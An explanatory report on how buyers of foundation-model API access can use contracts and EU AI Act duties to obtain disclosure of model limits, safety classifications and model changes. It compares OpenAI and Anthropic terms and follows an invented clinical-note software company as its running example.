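# Contract terms that make AI model providers disclose limits, safety classifications and model changes

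## What a buyer of model access is buying

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains for general use and on which many different products can run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which provide the most capable ("frontier") models, sell access to those models but keep the models themselves. The buyer's software sends text or images through an application programming interface (API) to the provider's computers, where the model produces an answer. The provider charges by volume. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its record of API changes, lists GPT-6 Sol at standard rates of $2 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) sent and $10 per million returned.

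Legally, the buyer acquires permission to use a service for a period. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard Services Agreement grants a "non-exclusive right to access and use the Services" and forbids the customer to try to discover their underlying components. Lawyers have mostly handled such purchases with their existing contracts for rented software. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, sets out the usual terms: the customer pays for access, the vendor maintains the model, the contract caps liability, and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool. The firm thinks these terms made reasonable sense while a human made every consequential decision. It now sees sophisticated buyers asking for performance warranties and audit rights, and vendors resisting some of those requests.

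A buyer on these terms depends on a model that it cannot inspect and that the provider can alter or withdraw. Three kinds of disclosure reduce that dependence: the model's known capability limits, its safety classification, and notice before it changes. For each kind, what the buyer can obtain depends on whom it contracts with, what it has bought and which document contains the promise to disclose.

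### Three ways to buy

The simplest way to buy access is to contract directly with the provider. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a buyer in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK contracts with Anthropic Ireland, and a buyer anywhere else with Anthropic, PBC. The terms bind the buyer once it consents to them or uses the service, whichever comes first. A buyer can also order and pay through a reseller. With OpenAI, the buyer then signs the order form with the reseller, but the main agreement is still between the buyer and OpenAI.

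Many organisations instead use models through the cloud platform where they already rent computing. The seller then depends on the model. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its own models there under a version of its commercial terms. AWS sells the Qwen models, which Alibaba develops. Using a model counts as accepting its terms, so an engineer who switches from Anthropic's Claude to Qwen changes who their company has a contract with, without signing anything. A developer can also have rights against cloud customers it does not sell to. Microsoft offers Black Forest Labs' models in its Foundry service and names the developer as a third-party beneficiary of certain terms in its customer contract, so Black Forest Labs can enforce those terms against customers.

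The third route is to buy a finished software product with a model inside it. Microsoft, for example, includes Anthropic's models in its enterprise online services. Microsoft's product terms govern their use, and Anthropic acts as a subprocessor, which means it handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft is withdrawing an earlier option that let customers use the same models under Anthropic's separate commercial terms. Some software vendors also pass on their suppliers' terms. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) make the models that Hyland offers through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and the model developers' terms, so Hyland's customers must follow the rules of companies they never negotiated with.

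Cloud platforms, resellers and software vendors are intermediaries between the model provider and the buyer. A buyer can generally enforce a promise only against the company that made it. OpenAI's agreement explicitly excludes third-party rights, so a clinic that buys software built on an OpenAI model cannot sue OpenAI under the software vendor's contract with OpenAI.

### What sits behind a model's name

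A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and they determine how it turns an input into an answer. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually dated, that a buyer can request by its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the buyer changing anything. For example, OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" points to the model in use in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026, and each time recommended other models for production use.

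A buyer cannot tell from the form of a model's name whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias for the most recent one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming with the 4.6 generation and now lists this confusion as a common misconception.

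Buyers reach even a fixed snapshot through a serving stack, which is everything around the weights that shapes an answer: hidden instructions, safety filters, routing between models, numerical precision and hardware. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model identifier but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which uses the model's probabilities to pick each next token. Anthropic says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

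OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug that had degraded the model's understanding of images, and it kept the same model name. The bug was in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into a form the model can process. A buyer who submitted the same scanned form on 23 September and again on 26 September could have received a misread date the first time and the correct date the second. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, but only when it announced the fix, so customers could not test the fix beforehand.

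Two earlier entries in the same record describe smaller changes. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a minor image-encoder bug in GPT-5.4 and told customers they didn't need to do anything. In February 2026, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its inference stack, the systems that run the trained model, and said the weights were unchanged. That is useful to know, but the faster stack could still have altered some answers.

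### The layers of the contract

A buyer of an off-the-shelf product usually starts from the seller's standard terms. *Contract clauses*, Open Contracting Partnership's guidance for public procurement teams, recommends that such buyers do a gap analysis, which compares those terms with their own requirements. The analysis has to cover several documents because the terms for model access are normally spread across them.

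| Layer | Usual contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Order form | Products, quantities, price, period, any negotiated terms | Both parties agree |
| Main agreement | Payment, confidentiality, warranties, liability, disputes | Provider updates it on notice |
| Service-specific terms | Extra rules for particular products | Provider updates them on notice |
| Policies | Forbidden uses, supported countries | Provider updates them on notice |
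| Documentation pages | Technical descriptions, model identifiers, instructions | Provider edits the page |

When the documents conflict, OpenAI ranks the order form first, then the service-specific terms, then the main agreement, then its policies. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise prevail over its main terms for the services they cover. A healthcare company that read only OpenAI's main agreement would miss the statement in the higher-ranking *Service terms* (2026) that OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating patients. The service terms also have their own rule that they override the customer's agreement, and that rule does not mention order forms. A buyer who negotiates a promise into an order form would therefore be safer adding a sentence that the promise prevails over the service terms too.

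Some documents are not part of the contract. OpenAI treats any terms in a customer's purchase order as void, and its agreement supersedes earlier communications. If a salesperson describes a model's weaknesses in an email, the description is unlikely to count as a contractual promise unless the buyer has it copied into the order form.

Documentation pages are the most awkward layer because they contain much of what a buyer wants to rely on but may not be part of the contract. Anthropic states on such a page that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". However, the clause in its commercial terms that defines the parties' entire understanding lists the usage policy, the pricing page and several other documents, but not documentation pages. A buyer who wanted to enforce the statement would first have to argue that it is part of the contract. OpenAI, by contrast,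 promises that its services will conform "in all material respects" to its documentation. This documentation warranty gives the pages legal weight.

The provider can still rewrite its documentation pages. OpenAI must give thirty days' notice of contract updates it considers material, and Anthropic's updates normally take effect thirty days after posting or notice, but both rules concern the contract terms and neither mentions documentation. A signed order form is more secure, because OpenAI's later updates to its agreement and policies do not apply to order forms already signed, except for changes required by law and services launched afterwards.

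### Promises and remedies

A warranty is a promise that something is true or will remain true. If it turns out to be false, the buyer can claim for breach, generally without having to prove carelessness. A duty to inform requires a party to pass on certain information when a stated event occurs. A provider can breach this duty by staying silent even if the event itself was permissible, so the duty is well suited to model changes that the provider insists on being free to make.

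OpenAI must email the customer if an update materially reduces the services' functionality. The customer then has a termination right, meaning it can end the contract early, if it gives thirty days' notice within five business days. Leaving may be expensive because any unpaid minimum commitment becomes due immediately unless the customer terminates for cause.

A service credit is a reduction in the bill when the service misses a measured target, most often uptime, the share of time for which the service is available. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026), an article on AI vendor agreements, points out a weakness in targets of that sort: a model can be available throughout and still give degraded answers, in which case it is functionally impaired while the target is met. (In OpenAI's contracts "Service Credits" means something else, a balance that the customer has prepaid or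 received as a promotion.)

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses when an outsider brings a claim against them. OpenAI and Anthropic both indemnify customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property. Neither standard indemnity covers claims by a patient or client harmed by a wrong answer.

The liability cap is the most that one party can be made to pay the other, so it limits the value of nearly all the terms above. Both providers set the cap at what the customer paid over the preceding twelve months, with exceptions that include indemnities. Both also largely exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. A buyer that spent $600,000 in the year before a breach could ordinarily recover no more than that amount, even if its losses were larger.

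### The three disclosures

A capability limitation is a task or condition in which the provider knows the model is unreliable, such as reading handwriting or following a very long document. Disclosure lets the buyer decide whether to use the model, for which tasks, and where a person should check its work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms already make customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purpose, so a buyer can fairly argue that it needs the provider's test results. Providers publish some of these results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

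A safety classification is the risk category that a provider or a law assigns to a model based on what it could do if misused or out of control. Buyers need it mainly to meet their own obligations, for example to regulators, insurers or customers. National Law Review recommends a related clause that requires the vendor to disclose whether its system is "high-risk" under applicable law and to report any change in that status, and that lets the customer terminate if the system becomes high-risk. A contract should treat high-risk status separately from the safety classification because, under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" usually depends on what a system is for, so a model with modest capabilities can be part of a high-risk product.

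A model-change notice is a warning that the provider must give before making a specified kind of change to the model or its serving stack, so that the buyer has time to retest. The most drastic change is retirement, after which requests to the model fail. Announcing the retirement date in advance is called deprecation. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI gave users six months' notice that its transcription model whisper-1 would shut down on 26 February 2027. By contrast, customers learned of the image fix in GPT-6 Sol only after it had happened.

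### A running example

NoteCo is an invented company that sells clinical-note software to clinics and hospitals in the United States and Ireland. With the patient's consent, the software records a consultation and transcribes it. It sends the transcript and any scanned referral letters to a frontier model, which drafts the note. A clinician corrects the draft and signs it. NoteCo worries most about notes that give a wrong dose or omit an allergy.

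NoteCo buys model access for its American customers directly from the provider, under the standard agreement and a signed order form, and pays about $50,000 a month. It has signed the provider's health-data addendum, an extra contract that providers such as OpenAI require before a customer may process protected health information. For its Irish customers, NoteCo uses the same model through a cloud platform. The clinics and hospitals have contracts only with NoteCo.

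NoteCo requests a dated snapshot of the model. Before adopting a new snapshot, NoteCo runs 400 past consultations through it and has clinicians grade the notes, which takes four weeks. Its hospital contracts require it to give thirty days' written notice of any material change to the software.

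## What providers' standard terms promise, and how far they can be negotiated

NoteCo bought access under its provider's standard agreement, so it has only the rights in that agreement on any point its order form doesn't cover. Those rights differ a good deal between providers. OpenAI gives a documentation warranty and must tell customers about reduced functionality. Anthropic's commercial terms include neither commitment. They provide the services "as is" and don't require Anthropic to announce model changes.

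OpenAI has revised its agreement since May 2025, and the newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms. Its extracts show that the newer version still gives customers five business days to choose termination. The documentation promise has the same wording in the May 2025 agreement and in OpenAI's version for US federal customers, which the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, approved on 30 April 2026. The promise is therefore very likely in the January version too, but a buyer should check the current text before relying on it.

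### The terms side by side

| Term | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic commercial terms | OpenAI, federal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Services match the documentation in all material respects | None about the quality of the service | Same as May 2025 |
| Disclaimer | Otherwise "as is"; no promise of accurate output | Services and outputs "as is" | Same as May 2025 |
| Changing the service | Must notify if functionality materially falls; customer may then leave | No duty to announce changes | No material reduction without the government's consent; refund for discontinued services |
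| Changing the terms | Thirty days' notice if OpenAI judges the change material | Takes effect thirty days after posting or notice | Material changes need both signatures |
| Suspension | Legal requirement, breach, late payment, security emergency | Breach, late payment, attack or risk, legal bar, higher costs, loss of a supplier | Legal requirement or security emergency; federal dispute rules cover suspension for violations |
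| Termination | Either side, mainly for uncorrected material breach or insolvency | Either side at any time; Anthropic gives thirty days' notice | Federal dispute rules; OpenAI keeps performing during a dispute |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments, with exceptions | Twelve months' fees, except indemnities | As May 2025, with further exceptions for fraud and for negligent injury or death |
| Audit reports | Latest security reports, once a year on request | No clause | Same as May 2025 |

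Anthropic's termination clause makes it easier for a buyer to leave, but it also increases the risk that a buyer who wants to stay will lose the service. The customer can end the contract at any time without giving a reason, and Anthropic can do the same on thirty days' notice. OpenAI's agreement gives neither side a general right to do this. NoteCo needs four weeks to test a replacement model and then thirty days to warn its hospitals, 58 days in all. If its provider could end the contract on thirty days' notice, NoteCo might have to keep its software running for about four weeks without an approved model.

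The grounds for suspension also differ. OpenAI's "security emergency" concerns how the customer or its users use the service. Anthropic can suspend access for reasons unrelated to the customer, including an attack on its services, the loss of a supplier or a material increase in the cost of providing the services. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes.

The audit reports are of limited use for model disclosure. OpenAI's reports cover its security policies and controls, so NoteCo could not learn from them how often a model misreads a dose. They are also confidential, and a customer may share them only with its affiliates, employees, contractors and agents, so NoteCo could not pass them on to its hospitals. Anthropic makes similar reports available through its online Trust & Compliance Center, although its commercial terms do not require it to. They include a SOC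 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor tests a company's controls over a period.

Both companies offer far less for anything they label a beta or preview. OpenAI gives no warranties for beta services, so the documentation promise does not cover them, and its main agreement lets it change them without notice. Anthropic limits its liability for betas and previews to $1,000 or the customer's fees over the past twelve months, whichever is lower. An engineer could therefore give up most of NoteCo's contractual protection by changing a line of code to switch from a released model to a preview of the next one.

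### When OpenAI has to tell customers about an update

OpenAI must notify customers by email when an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The agreement doesn't define "materially", and in practice OpenAI is the first to judge whether a reduction is material, because it decides whether to send the email. The clause also doesn't require the email to arrive before the update takes effect.

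Many changes that matter to a buyer fall outside the clause because they don't clearly reduce anything. A new safety filter might make a model decline a few more questions about opioid doses while every advertised feature still works. Another update might improve answers on average but make them worse on handwritten letters. The repair to image handling in GPT-6 Sol was an improvement, so the clause would not have required notice of it.

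When a notice does come, the customer has only five business days from receipt to decide, and OpenAI treats notice emailed to the customer's account address as given when sent. If that address belongs to an engineer who is on leave, the period could run out before anyone responsible reads the message. Even if someone read the notice promptly, NoteCo would have to decide about three weeks before its clinicians finished grading the test notes. The clause also offers only one remedy, so a customer that wants to stay has no right under it to an explanation, the old version or a lower price.

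Still, this is more than Anthropic's customers have in their contract. Anthropic publishes a good deal about its models and versions, including retirement dates, but its commercial terms don't oblige it to continue. They also exclude any warranty arising from a "course of dealing or performance" (the parties' past conduct), so a customer could not easily argue that years of punctual announcements amounted to a promise to continue them.

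### What the documentation warranty is worth

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the Services Agreement replaced, contained the documentation warranty in almost the same words. The warranty works best for specific, checkable statements. For example, if OpenAI documents that a model accepts files of up to 100 pages and the service begins to reject files over 60 pages, the customer can point to the documentation, show the failed requests and claim that the service no longer conforms.

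This promise gives customers much less protection over the quality of answers. In the same part of the agreement, OpenAI declines to guarantee the accuracy of "Customer Content", which it defines to include the model's output. One note with a wrong dose would therefore be weak evidence of a breach. A claim becomes more plausible if the documentation gives an accuracy figure. If it reported 97% on a named transcription test, and the customer ran the same test properly and got 85%, OpenAI would have to explain why the gap was not material, or why the figure described a past result rather than the service the customer bought.

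A more basic weakness is that OpenAI can rewrite the documentation the warranty depends on. Its definition of "Services" includes the associated documentation, so its right to update the services appears to cover the documentation too. The warranty doesn't tie the documentation to a date, so the natural reading is that the service must match the documentation as it stands at the time. On that reading, OpenAI complies if it lowers the page limit and updates the documentation to match on the same day.

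The customer could make two arguments in reply. OpenAI defines documentation as whatever it "provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available", which isn't limited to the latest edition. Withdrawing a documented feature might also be a material reduction in functionality, which would bring back the duty to notify and the right to leave. Either argument could fail, and testing them would be expensive.

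Documentation also places duties on the customer. OpenAI requires customers to follow the documentation on its developer site when using its APIs, and the warranty covers only use that complies with the agreement. If OpenAI added an instruction not to use a model for medical dictation, NoteCo could lose warranty coverage and breach the service terms without changing its software.

A buyer can deal with most of this by attaching dated copies of the important pages to a signed order form and adding that later edits will not reduce the warranty. OpenAI's federal agreement partly does this by attaching the service-specific terms and data-processing addendum, which gives the government a fixed copy of each, but it keeps the open-ended definition of documentation.

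#### Whether a system card counts

A system card could fall within OpenAI's definition of documentation, because OpenAI makes it publicly available and it documents the model. But the definition might not cover it, because "documentation" in a software contract usually means technical descriptions and instructions for use. OpenAI uses the word that way in its service terms when it directs customers to the developer site.

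Courts often resolve a real ambiguity against the party that drafted the contract, which would help a customer here. OpenAI's agreement doesn't exclude that rule, but Anthropic's terms do, by providing that neither party counts as the drafter. The exclusion makes little difference on this point, because Anthropic gives no documentation warranty and includes documentation among the services it provides "as is".

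Even if a system card counts as documentation, some of its contents are more useful to the customer than others. A statement that a particular filter checks every request describes the running service, so the customer can claim if the provider switches the filter off. A test score from before release records a past result, so it stays true however the service performs later. A disclosed weakness may even help the provider. If the card warns that the model often confuses similar drug names, a model that confuses them is behaving as documented.

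That last point gives the provider a reason to write its limits down, which helps a buyer who wants disclosure. It also means that the buyer will probably have no claim for the failures the card lists. The parties can settle whether the card is part of the contract by naming it, with its date, as documentation in the order form.

### Changes to the contract itself

Both providers can amend their standard terms without the customer's agreement. OpenAI decides "in its sole judgment" whether a change is material enough to need thirty days' notice. Other changes take effect on the day it posts them. A customer that keeps using the service accepts the change.

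A customer that objects to an amendment may stop using the service or terminate under the agreement's termination clause. That clause allows termination only when the other party has committed a material breach and failed to correct it, or has closed or become insolvent, so an unwelcome amendment does not qualify. A customer with a minimum spending commitment could stop using the service and still owe the money.

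How far an existing order is protected from later amendments depends on how the buyer placed it. OpenAI does not protect orders placed through an automated web page, so a company that bought that way gets the amended terms, while a company that signed an order form mostly keeps the old ones. When a contract renews, the version of OpenAI's policies in force on that date applies, including the service-specific terms. A buyer should compare that version with the old one before letting the contract renew.

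Anthropic's commercial terms don't exempt signed orders from updates to the terms. Updates usually take effect after thirty days, but those that respond to a change in the law take effect immediately. No update applies retroactively, and any other amendment needs both parties' signatures. A buyer that negotiates a special promise with Anthropic should add that later updates to the standard terms won't override it, because the amendment clause leaves this unclear.

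OpenAI and Anthropic seem to rewrite their main agreements rarely. ConductAtlas compared captures of OpenAI's agreement from 19 and 26 May 2026 and found that only one of 215 sentences had changed, by a few words in the page header. In October 2026, it found that Anthropic's commercial terms still carried the date 17 June 2025. Other contract documents change more readily. For example, OpenAI updated its service terms on 13 November 2026.

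Anthropic promises on its legal web page to email customers when it updates its commercial terms, data-processing addendum, usage policy, list of supported regions or service-specific terms. The promise doesn't cover its documentation pages, so a buyer has to watch those itself or pay a tracking service to do it.

### Why providers prefer one set of terms

A provider runs the same model for all its customers. If it promised one of them not to change the model's behaviour, it would have to hold back improvements for everyone or keep a separate system for that customer. OpenAI runs a separate environment for federal agencies that need FedRAMP authorisation, the US government's security approval for cloud services. Those agencies use their own API address and a restricted set of approved models, and OpenAI warns them that new features may arrive late or with limits.

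Price is another reason. At GPT-6 Sol's rates, NoteCo pays about two cents to process a 5,000-token consultation transcript and generate a 1,000-token draft note. The provider doesn't know the patient, can't see whether a clinician checked the draft and sells the same service to people writing advertisements. It could not accept responsibility for clinical errors at that price. Anthropic writes this reasoning into its contract, where both parties agree that the limits on liability are "an essential basis of the bargain".

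Providers also need to act quickly. A company that discovers a way to extract dangerous instructions from its model will want to block it the same day, which it couldn't do if it had to give every customer thirty days' warning. Even without an emergency, separate notice periods for thousands of customers would be hard to administer.

These are good reasons to refuse a warranty of accuracy or a veto over changes, but weaker reasons to refuse notice. A provider can send one message to all its customers at almost no extra cost, and an exception for urgent security fixes would address the worry about speed. OpenAI already accepts a duty to notify all customers of material reductions in functionality, so a request to widen that duty is easier for it to agree to than a private exception for one customer.

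### Who obtains different terms

Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, and much of the evidence about them comes from lawyers and consultants who sell advice on negotiation. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises both buyers and sellers, says it sees more deals with commitments on performance benchmarks and accuracy thresholds, and with duties to fix the problem when output falls short. It says that thresholds take a long time to create, and that the change is slow and occurs mainly in deals where AI performs critical tasks. The firm doesn't count contracts, and it writes about AI vendors in general. Many of these vendors sell finished software, which they can tailor more easily than a model provider can alter a model shared by many customers.

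A customer who clicks through an online purchase gets the standard terms. Even a signed contract may not have been negotiated. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* takes effect only when both companies have signed it, but the text is xAI's form. A signed order form does at least give a small buyer a place to add a promise from the provider.

The most specific figures for mid-sized companies come from Redress Compliance's *Anthropic Claude 2026. Negotiate the enterprise contract on your terms* (2026), a sales page from a consultancy that negotiates these contracts for buyers. According to the page, OpenAI and Anthropic each have fewer than fifty sales staff worldwide, who focus on deals above $100 million. It also reports that negotiations rarely start for deals below $10 million, and that discounts of 5 to 25 percent depend on the size of the commitment. These figures deserve some caution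 because the consultancy gains if buyers think they need help.

NoteCo's small spending also means that its threat to leave would not carry much weight with Anthropic. PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, counts more than 1,000 Anthropic customers that each spend over $1 million a year, while NoteCo spends about $600,000. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's share-sale prospectus that Anthropic took about $13.1 billion from usage-based business customers in the first half of 2026. If NoteCo were one of those customers, it would have supplied roughly one dollar in every 44,000.

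Very large buyers have more to offer, but outsiders can seldom see what they get in return. ServiceNow, a major business software company, signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026), the companies did not disclose the terms, although the Wall Street Journal reported that ServiceNow had made a revenue commitment.

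The US government is the exception, because its version of the contract is public. The government obtained the right to refuse a material reduction in service, and a refund of unused fees if OpenAI discontinues something the government has bought. These two terms are hard to reconcile, because discontinuing a service would normally be a material reduction, which the government can refuse. OpenAI also dropped arbitration and the rule that unpaid minimum commitments fall due at once when a contract ends early.

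OpenAI's Government Addendum states that the changes were made because the company's usual terms were inconsistent with procurement laws and regulations, so they were not all the result of bargaining power. A private company that spent as much could not rely on those laws. It could, however, cite the federal version as evidence that OpenAI is able to operate under a consent requirement, which would make it harder for OpenAI to refuse one as unworkable.

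The warranty, the disclaimer of accuracy and the audit clause in the federal version are identical to those in the May 2025 agreement. The consent requirement covers only material reductions, so under these terms OpenAI can still change a model's behaviour in other ways without telling the government.

A smaller buyer probably has the best chance to negotiate when the provider wants a commitment. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $475 billion on future cloud computing, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic is increasingly trying to move business customers into multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, offering cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend. At the end of June 2026, its contracted revenue still to come (its "remaining performance obligations") was about $10.8 billion, less than it had earned in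 the previous six months.

A buyer that takes the discount can't cancel, so it depends far more on what the provider does to the model. Redress Compliance's *The Clauses That Actually Define Your Anthropic Deal* argues that a low token price in a rigid contract without protection against model deprecation is worse than a slightly higher price with that protection. NoteCo could offer a two-year commitment of $1.2 million and ask for dated documentation, notices to an address that several people read, and six weeks instead of five business days to decide whether to leave. It may not get a meeting, judging by the consultancy's figures. If it does, it should settle those terms before it signs, because afterwards the provider will already have the commitment.

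## Disclosures the law already requires

NoteCo may spend too little to get a meeting with its provider's sales staff, but the law requires some disclosures regardless of what a customer spends. European law requires model providers to give information to companies that build on their models, and California requires them to publish a report on each new model. A buyer should collect this material before it negotiates, because a provider can hardly claim that a document is too sensitive or too expensive to produce if the law already requires the provider to disclose it.

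A buyer can demand a legally required disclosure in its own name if the provider owes it to customers. If the provider owes it to the public or to a regulator, a public authority usually enforces the duty.

### Information for companies that build on a model

The EU's AI Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to write documentation for these models, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to integrate the model into their own AI systems (European Commission, *Article 53*). The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.

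NoteCo qualifies because it builds the model into a product that it sells in Ireland. An Irish hospital that only uses the product does not qualify. A bank that writes its own software around a model and runs it under its own name would probably qualify, but a bank whose staff use a finished chat assistant would not. The right depends on integrating the model, not on buying it, so NoteCo can approach the developer directly even though it buys its Irish access through a cloud platform.

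The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that model providers must give downstream companies. Providers can record this information in the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The form marks which items go to downstream companies and which go only to the authorities. Providers should send downstream companies their items without being asked.

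| Subject | What a downstream company receives | Use to NoteCo |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, versions covered, release dates | Shows whether the document covers its snapshot |
| Purpose | Intended or restricted uses; suitable or unsuitable kinds of system | May reveal a restriction on clinical use |
| Rules | Acceptable use policy; type of licence | Mostly repeats the contract |
| Inputs and outputs | Text, images, audio or video, with maximum sizes | Shows whether a long consultation will fit |
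| Design | General description of the architecture; a range for the number of parameters | Little |
| Integration | Tools, instructions, software and hardware needed | Useful to engineers |
| Training data | Types of data, broad sources, how the provider cleaned it | Little, because the categories are broad |

The form recommends only 20 words on architecture and 200 on intended uses. A provider can describe either the uses it intends or those it restricts, so it could list translation, drafting and data analysis without mentioning medicine. The form also has a field for the subject areas of the training data, with healthcare as an example, but only the authorities receive that information.

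Neither list includes an error rate or a test result. Article 53 requires the provider to document its evaluation results, but this documentation is for the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) and national authorities, which receive it on request. NoteCo could have every item in the table and still not know how often the model misreads a handwritten dose.

### Asking for more than the minimum

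The annex sets only a minimum, and the duty to provide a good understanding of limitations goes further. A downstream company can argue that a list of file formats and licence terms doesn't give it that understanding. The code of practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, supports this argument by requiring signatories to publish contact details for requests for information and to supply additional information that a downstream company needs. They must supply it within a reasonable time and, barring exceptional circumstances, no later than 14 days after receiving the request.

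NoteCo could ask what the provider knows about errors in drug names, handwritten dates and long recordings, and which tests it learned this from. If NoteCo asked on the day it began testing a new snapshot, it should get the answer about halfway through the four weeks its clinicians need for testing.

One of the provider's two possible grounds for refusing is that the code covers information necessary for a good understanding of the model "and" for compliance with the Act. The provider could read these as two conditions and require a request to meet both. NoteCo might then fail the second, because software that drafts notes for a clinician to correct probably isn't high-risk under the Act, which leaves NoteCo few obligations to cite. NoteCo could reply that the article describes two purposes of the same documentation and that either is enough. Relying on that reading alone would be risky,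 so its request should also name any duty under the Act that the answer would help it meet.

The other ground is secrecy, because Article 53 protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The provider must still convey a good understanding of the model, but this protection affects how much detail it has to give. For example, it might describe the kinds of handwriting that cause errors but withhold the test images. The recipient must keep any confidential information it receives confidential, so NoteCo should get permission before forwarding an answer to its hospitals.

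The 14-day promise covers only companies that signed the code's transparency chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Alibaba, whose Qwen models AWS sells, isn't on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 53. A provider is exempt from the duty to inform downstream companies about a model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and certain other information. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for the most advanced ones.

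These rules help much less with model changes. Signatories promise to update the documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep old editions for ten years after the model reaches the market. They don't promise to warn anyone before a change or to give downstream companies the old editions. NoteCo should save a dated copy of each edition it receives.

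### Written agreements for high-risk systems

Companies that make high-risk systems will have a stronger right. Article 25(4) requires these companies and their suppliers to sign a written agreement. It must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the maker needs to comply fully with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* includes a 2026 amendment that names AI models among the things supplied. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not.

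A company that sells software for screening job applications has to show that its system is accurate enough, which it can't do without knowing something about the model inside. Article 25(4) requires both the company and the model provider to reach an agreement, so a model provider that knowingly supplies the system can't refuse just because it never negotiates its standard terms.

The article doesn't say how much the supplier must disclose. Schnurr (2026) proposes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a request should be valid only if the information is needed to meet a specific obligation under the Act. On this view, the supplier should at least provide relevant information that the maker can't reasonably obtain for itself. The screening company could measure the model's accuracy on its own applications, but testing wouldn't reveal that the supplier plans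 to replace a filter next month. Schnurr also proposes that the system's maker should be able to request more information about inputs that have a greater effect on the system's risks. That would favour buyers of foundation models, since the model produces most of such a system's behaviour.

Other proposals in the paper favour suppliers. Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only where the supplier has a direct contract with the maker concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier that marketed its model for those uses, or knew of them and accepted them, could not rely on the exclusion. These are recommendations, not settled law. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Microsoft and Apple. Both companies have an interest in narrow duties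 for suppliers.

Trade secrets are a likely point of dispute here too. Article 25(5) expressly protects them in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. A buyer could cite the omission, but that argument would probably not succeed, because Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. Schnurr suggests that the companies exchange sensitive material, such as performance data, confidentially, or that an independent third party check it and report the result.

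The 2026 amendments also added the phrase "known limitations and failure modes" to Article 25(2). That paragraph applies when, for example, a company gives someone else's AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original maker must then tell the company about those limitations and failure modes and give it targeted access for testing, unless the maker clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. Other buyers can still put the phrase in a contract, and a provider would find it hard to argue that wording taken from the law is too vague to follow.

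### Which EU duties apply now

Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of models placed on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rules described in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A buyer still using a model from early 2025 may therefore have to wait for documentation that a buyer of a newer model can demand today.

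Article 25 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. A forced move to a new underlying model could be such a change, which would bring an older product under the Act.

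The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, restrict its sale and impose fines. *Article 101* caps fines for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where discussions aren't enough.

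A downstream company can itself report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, using the form in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complainant must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the allegation. NoteCo should therefore make its request in writing and keep the reply. A complaint may get the documents released, but the procedure offers no compensation and sets no deadline for a decision. The Act doesn't expressly entitle a downstream company to damages either, so a court claim would depend on national law.

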